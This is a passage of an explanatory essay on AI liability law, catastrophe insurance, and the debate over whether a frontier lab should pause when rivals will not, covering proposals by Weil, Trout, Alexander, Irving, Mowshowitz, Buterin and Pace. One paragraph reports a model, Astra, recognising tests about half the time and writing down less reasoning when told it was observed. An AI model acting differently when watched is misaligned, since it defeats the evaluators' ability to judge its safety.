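The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from either, and a third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce a company's liability. Victims still have to link their injuries to a defective product, though courts can presume this link when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain.

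None of these laws contains a complete rule for several labs behind one catastrophe. A court would have to adapt the older doctrines:

| How the harm comes about | Doctrine that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists need both labs' models | The but-for test, which makes both labs causes | The terrorists' crime comes in between, so victims must show that the labs should have foreseen it |
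| Both labs' agents bring down a grid at once | The merged-fire rule | Logs may show that one attack came first |
| One lab strikes before a rival can | The earlier wrongdoer pays for the whole loss | The later lab owes nothing, however reckless it was |
| Many labs' agents overload a phone network | The causal-set comment | Courts have little experience with it, and trivial contributors escape |
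| Nobody can identify the model | A reversed burden of proof, or shares of the market or the risk | Models are unequally dangerous, and some developers may be out of reach |
| Two labs each fail to shut down one system | Prosser's claim for a lost lawsuit | Few courts have accepted it |

Under most of these doctrines, the victims also have to prove that each lab was careless. That could be harder than proving causation if judges have no agreed standard for how carefully a lab should train a frontier model.

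### A catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue

Even a perfect rule about causation would do little to deter a lab that could never pay for the damage it caused. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the lab can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion. A safety measure that costs $100 billion and halves the risk would prevent $500 billion of expected harm but save the lab at most $5 billion in expected liability, so a lab that cared only about money would refuse it. If the catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the courts, the lab's expected liability would be zero.

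Insurance normally helps with this, because insurers charge more for riskier conduct. But according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge labs for near misses. When a lab's system does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been disastrous, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster the lab risked. If an escaped model did $10 million of damage, and the evidence suggested that such an escape had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a $100 trillion catastrophe, the court would add $1 billion. The lab would pay while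 it was still solvent, and it would have a reason to prevent the next escape.

American courts would probably resist an award of that size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and these would be a hundred times the compensation. So Weil's proposal may need legislation.

Courts would also have to decide which risk to charge each lab for. If they charged each lab only for its marginal risk, the replacement excuse would still reduce the damages. In the earlier example where three labs race and the first powerful system decides everything, the total risk is 89.3 percent, but each lab's marginal risk is only 2.9 points, so together they would pay for less than a tenth of the total risk. Charging each lab for the chance that its own system would cause the catastrophe would avoid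 this, because those chances add up to the total risk.

Nuclear accident insurance is another model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, whoever caused it. The total available is about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each lab a financial reason to object to a rival's carelessness instead of using it as an excuse for its own. It would also let a careless lab pass part of its costs to the others, and $16 billion would cover little of the damage from the catastrophes that lab leaders describe.

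In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout suggests that the government should act as the insurer and charge developers fees in advance, based on expert estimates of the risk each one creates. Labs would then pay for that risk even if no court survived a catastrophe to assess the damage. The fees would be hard to set, because a panel of experts would have to agree on numbers for risks that nobody has measured, and the labs would have an obvious financial interest in the result.

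## Whether a lab should stop when its rivals will not

Lawsuits and insurance premiums could make it more expensive for a lab to continue, but for now the labs and their staff mostly decide for themselves whether to stop. In autumn 2026, several writers who agree that AI could kill everyone argued about what labs and their staff should do if their rivals won't stop. The dispute began with *Against SURA*, a post by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

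### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in a reply, Alexander says SURA's supporters believe that AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop, that employees who do should quit, even if they work on safety, and that countries that do should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Each demand applies whatever the company, employee or country expects its rivals to do. Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

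He does want a mutual pause. His first choice, Plan A, is a deal between governments, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out what it would need. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Software on the chips would eventually let either America or China halt the chips at any time. Neither country would have to trust the other, because neither could break the deal.

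If governments can't agree, Alexander's second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to pause among themselves, as part of what he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies first widen their lead as much as they can. They stop when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. If the careful companies had already left the race, they would have no lead to use.

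Alexander therefore accepts part of the first step of the replacement excuse. He expects the careless labs to carry on, but he thinks a catastrophe is more likely if they win. He rejects the second step because he thinks a careful lab makes a valuable difference by staying. He does not need the third step, that whoever makes no difference is not to blame.

The answer then depends on how much a lead would reduce the risk. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent, but thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 percent of the time. He reasoned that a really good Plan C is much better than what he expects to happen, so its risk should be a little less than half of the 25 percent. He did not estimate what researchers could achieve in the months available. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to think a lead of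 6 to 12 months would be enough.

The lab would also have to know whether it had succeeded. OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Plan C, a lab would face the same problem with a far more powerful system and a careless rival close behind.

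### Why "makes things worse" needs its own evidence

People who oppose a unilateral pause often say that it would be both useless and harmful. In an online discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, a commenter wrote that a halt by one company would probably be "ineffective at addressing the broader race dynamics" and would also favour "the least responsible actors". Both claims could be true, because the first is about how rivals behave and the second is about which of them gets ahead, but the first doesn't support the second.

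Suppose a lab's rivals would work at the same pace whether or not it left. If each lab is a separate danger, the lab's exit lowers the total risk. Its exit raises the risk only if the lab would have beaten a more dangerous rival to a decisive system, or if its safety research would have made other companies' systems safer. So even proof that the rivals won't react doesn't show whether an exit would help or harm.

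Anthropic relies mainly on the claim that leaving the race would do harm. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September, "You can't do safety from second place" (cited in Shapira 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Amodei's version is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition leads others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

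In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible, and that it could set an example from second place.

Amodei's story is awkward for the view that a lab's restraint changes nothing, because his strategy works only if rivals respond to what Anthropic does. If they copy its safety practices to recruit, they might also respond to a pause. They would lose much more by copying a pause, though, and in 2026 OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's outside evaluators but not its six-week delay.

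### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving thinks that Alexander chose too weak an opponent, and that Alexander admits this deep into his post. Alexander had made a similar complaint in March in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where a supporter keeps proposing a pause by both America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that America mustn't pause alone.

In Irving's plan, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps also its smaller research on making models more capable. It defines the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits every company. It also says it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it more compatible with theirs. The researchers stay at the company and move to safety or product work. If others don't pause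 in response, the lab resumes training.

This answers much of Alexander's objection. The lab keeps its staff, customers and existing models, so it could go back to Plan C. Irving doesn't have to assume that rivals will follow, only that the chance is high enough to be worth finding out. His plan therefore tests the first step of the excuse.

A pause by one lab can lower the expected risk even if its rivals will probably not follow. In the earlier race between a careful and a careless lab, the danger is 10 percent if the careful lab wins, 30 percent if the careless one does, and 20 percent overall. If a three-month pause by the careful lab cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent, the risk rises to 22 percent. Suppose that if the careless lab joins the pause, the extra research cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent. The careful lab then lowers the expected risk by pausing if the chance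 that its rival follows is more than one in six. If it left the race for good, the chance would have to be more than one in three, assuming there is no risk if both labs leave.

A lab could still back out or lose its lead during the trial, and a rival might pretend to follow. The lab would therefore need to decide beforehand how long to wait and what would count as following. The 2026 pauses don't provide the missing figure, because they were short and nobody had asked rivals to join on stated terms.

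Alexander could reply that a lab should promise to pause if others do, which risks nothing. Irving denies that companies would find this easier. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do.

Suppose labs A and B would each stop if they were 90 percent sure that the other had stopped, but inspections can make them only 70 percent sure. If each has made only a conditional promise, neither stops. If A instead stops first and resumes only when it is 90 percent sure that B is still training, the same evidence keeps A paused. Both approaches need somebody to judge the rival's conduct, but under Irving's plan doubt prolongs a pause instead of preventing one. A time limit on A's pause would keep B from exploiting it indefinitely.

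### If everyone reasoned this way

Mowshowitz believes that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from some version of Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks moderate pressure on labs to stop would probably help both plans, and that only an extreme campaign would damage Plan C.

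Mowshowitz also objects to Alexander's comparison between working on frontier AI and using it. He says it is just the argument that "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will", which he fully rejects. That description is only loosely accurate, because someone who compares a lab's engineer to a paying customer may mean that both contribute, so critics who pay for AI have no standing to condemn the engineer. But Mowshowitz is right that the two contribute very different amounts, since one subscription pays for a tiny part of a training run that the engineer helps to design.

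Mowshowitz rejects the excuse's third and fourth steps, but he leaves room for a lab to build dangerous AI if it could show that it was lowering the risk. He says he isn't a deontologist, someone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and he accepts that a person might have to do something "slightly evil" if the benefits were large enough.

Buterin asks what would happen if everyone behaved like the supporters of Plan C. He takes from Alexander's earlier essays the principle that we should treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander used to prefer honest debate to violence because debate favours whoever is right, whereas violence works equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks racing to build powerful AI is like violence in this respect, because each company believes it is the good one, and a company that is wrong about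 this can race just as hard as one that is right. He therefore sees little practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalist argument that America must win.

This is a strong objection to any rule that lets a lab race whenever it believes it is the most careful, since every lab could believe that. But the test doesn't clearly favour stopping alone either. If every lab followed the rule "stop if you think AI could kill everyone", the labs that don't think so would keep racing. The test shows which rules would be good if everyone followed them, but the labs need to know what to do when others don't.

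*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a reply in which Alexander says that he favours bargaining and has said so repeatedly. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the next step is to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender" if they try their hardest and fail.

### Which comparisons fit

Alexander defends this with four comparisons. He dislikes both main American parties but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because bad people would dominate it if good people left.

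In all four cases, leaving helps the worse side. They fit a race in which a careless lab would take the careful lab's place, but they fit less well when the careful lab is itself dangerous to everyone. A Democratic victory doesn't carry a 10 percent chance of killing both parties' voters, and a country that keeps its existing nuclear weapons isn't building a new kind that might go off by itself.

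Ben Pace, who also writes on LessWrong, builds his own comparisons around that danger. In the first, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, then defeat the cartels and restore democracy. In the second, a country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and another starts doing the same to stop it. In the third, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and a competitor sets out to be just as addictive, planning to make its product safe once it has everyone on its platform. In the last, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

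Pace's first two stories don't quite answer whether a lab should stop. In them, he asks what the government should do when it has defeated the first threat and can arrest the citizens too. Alexander would presumably agree that a government able to stop every lab should do so. The government in Pace's story can also remove the citizens' only justification, which nobody has yet done for AI labs. Pace's last two stories come closer, because a user or an employee has to decide while both dangerous projects continue.

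Pace argues persuasively that joining a race is different from remaining in one that began without you. Even if its rival is worse, a lab that joins also has to justify the new danger it creates. He and Alexander really differ over whether that danger replaces part of the old one or adds to it. Comparing the labs cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether a second lab takes the first one's place at the front or just makes it hurry.

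| Position | What it expects of rivals | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: press for a mutual pause and protect the careful labs' lead | Careless labs carry on if careful ones leave | Evidence that the careful labs' models are no safer, or that a lead of several months is too short to matter |
| Irving: pause, and resume if nobody follows | Some may follow, and waiting costs little | A well-publicised trial that no rival joins and that costs the lab its lead |
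| Mowshowitz: stop, unless there is a very good reason not to | They may carry on, but pressure can still help | Strong evidence that a particular lab lowers the total risk |
| Buterin: don't race on the strength of being the good side | They think they are the good side too | Proof that rivals refused a fair offer, and that one lab could win safely |
| Pace: treat the better racer as one more racer | Outsiders may be able to stop them | Proof that nobody can stop the careless lab, and that the careful one displaces it |

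### Working for a lab one thinks dangerous

An employee can justify taking a job at a lab without defending the lab as a whole. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in late 2025, wrote when he announced the move that the technology it was building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan to prevent this. He took the job to help shape the character of Anthropic's models. He could believe that the world would be better without Anthropic and still think he should work there, on the grounds that it would exist with or without him and he could make it somewhat safer.

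*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), which gives only Carlsmith's own views, distinguishes three things that keep AI development safe: progress in making new capabilities safe, the ability to measure the danger, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Someone inside a lab can work directly on the first two. Restraint is harder to supply from inside, because an employee's successful safety research may make the company more confident about going faster.

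Defending such a job therefore requires evidence about the job itself. A safety researcher has a good case if other labs adopt their methods, but a poor one if their work mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and so brings in money for larger training runs.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects all of this. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says she called Carlsmith a sellout, and that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. This is unfair as a claim about his sincerity, because a sincere person could make his calculation and get it wrong. A better argument for her view is that respected critics make a company look safer when they join it. The resulting harm could outweigh the benefits of their research, and it wouldn't show up in an assessment of the research alone.

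Others think some jobs are off limits. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* describes people who try to improve the world but won't break certain fixed rules to do it. Its example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones. Some gun owner always thinks the current leader is a disaster, so without the rule every leader would face constant attempts. The same reasoning could support a rule against building a technology that might kill everyone, even to keep it out of worse hands, because some founder will always believe the other founders are worse. Such a rule would restrain the careful lab whether or not its calculation was correct, because the rule exists to guard against unreliable calculations of this kind.

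However, AI research is harder to recognise than assassination, which nearly everyone knows when they see it. A rule against "building dangerous AI" would have to distinguish, say, training a frontier model from testing one for an outside evaluator. People who accept the rule could still disagree about which jobs it forbids.

### Saying "we will if you will"

The least demanding option between racing and stopping alone is for a lab to say publicly that it would stop if others did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and every country would join it. "I think so", he replied, adding that coordination would be hard. Shapira, in *Special Report*, complains that one of Google DeepMind's policy leads later mocked the idea with a meme, which left it unclear whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

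He has at least told rivals what he would prefer. But he was answering a question about every company and every country stopping, which will probably never happen. A lab that wanted its rivals to accept its offer could name the four or five it had in mind and say which training runs it would halt and how it would check that the others had done the same.

Promises to stop only if rivals stop can also deadlock, because if five labs each wait for the other four to stop, none of them will. Treaties commonly avoid this by taking effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. Labs could similarly sign a commitment that binds them only once every named company has signed, and then requires them all to stop on the same day. Government approval would reduce the antitrust risk. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes a similar mutual pause, which would start at an agreed danger sign and end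 when agreed safety conditions were met. Companies could keep running their existing chatbots throughout.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an older conditional promise. If a project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise applies when the rival in front is careful, which is the opposite of the case the labs complain about. OpenAI would also be the judge of whether the rival qualified.

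### Slowing down and moving staff

A lab can also slow down without stopping. Anthropic, for example, is delaying its next model but continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The argument that leaving would make things worse doesn't count against such a delay, as long as the lab is ahead. A lab with a three-month lead over a careless rival could take two months longer over its next model and still finish first. A lab that defends itself by saying it is careful ought to explain why it doesn't use some of its lead to take more care.

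Alexander would answer that a lead is more useful later, when the most dangerous systems arrive and better models can help with the safety research. That is reasonable if a lab can build a lead now and keep it until then. It can't if its rivals advance by copying it, because going faster then speeds them up too.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some evidence for this. It estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American labs' work. They train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American labs have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from published research. So if American labs held back every new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would learn from each one six months later, and the gap might hardly change.

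America would lose more of its lead under limits on computing power, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing as the one before. If it takes four times as much, for example, a lab that gave up half its computing power would fall only half a step behind.

These estimates concern a whole country. If one American lab held back while the others went on releasing models, Chinese labs could copy the others. The findings therefore weaken the case against a national slowdown much more than the case against a slowdown by one lab. Holding back releases also leaves the labs free to build more powerful models in private, so it does not reduce the danger that one of those models escapes.

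A lab that slows down needs other work for its capability researchers. If it dismisses them, rivals can hire them within weeks to do the work it gave up. Irving's plan avoids this by moving them to safety and product work. Some would probably leave anyway, because they joined to build the most powerful models. The lab would face the same problem with its chips, since renting them to a competitor during the pause could speed up the race.

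### What a lab still owes if stopping is futile

Even if a lab has shown that stopping alone would achieve nothing, it has done so by assuming that its rivals' plans are fixed, so it still has reason to try to change them. Parfit made this point about people who could persuade a group to do better. For a frontier lab, it means making its rivals a specific offer and supporting inspections that would let everyone check that the others were keeping to any resulting agreement. A lab could open its own data centres to inspection before any law required it, so that the methods would be ready when governments wanted them.

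It also means not opposing a rule that would bind everybody. If a company says it can't stop because its competitors won't, that gives it no reason to oppose a law that would stop them all. It may have other reasons, such as the law being badly drafted or leaving out foreign labs. But a lab that fought every such law would be helping to create the situation it uses as its excuse.

The lab owes the public an honest account of the danger, even if nobody acts on it. A doctor who can't cure a patient still has to tell him what is wrong, because the patient has decisions of his own to make. People who live with the risk from AI likewise have decisions to make, such as whom to vote for, where to work and what their children should study, and they can't object to a risk they haven't heard about.

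Labs already say that AI is dangerous. A lab would tell us more by saying that it is going ahead only because others may, and that it would rather the government stopped every lab, including itself. Amodei came close to this in November when he asked Congress to consider letting the government block training runs. A chief executive who says such things is especially credible, because the policy would cost his company money. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs have also signed an open letter on pacing the frontier, according to Shapira's reference list.

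Warnings can backfire, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it. A lab can reduce this problem by publishing what it knows in detail, including its accidents, the tests its models failed and its own estimates of the risk. This informs investors, but also legislators and rival engineers who might act to reduce the risk.

Even if stopping would be futile, a lab isn't justified in adding to the danger. If it stays in the race because it is more careful than its rivals, it has to remain more careful, and it can't use their speed as a reason to drop a test. If it stays because it thinks its exit would make no difference, it should still avoid actions that would increase the danger, such as hiring away a rival's safety team or announcing that it intends to win.

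Finally, the lab has to keep checking whether stopping is still futile. A competitor might go bankrupt, a government might pass a law, or a serious accident might change what other companies are prepared to do. Staff who have spent years getting used to the race may be slow to notice, as most of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project were when Germany dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb. A lab could guard against this by publishing in advance a list of events that would make it reconsider, and letting outsiders judge whether they had happened.
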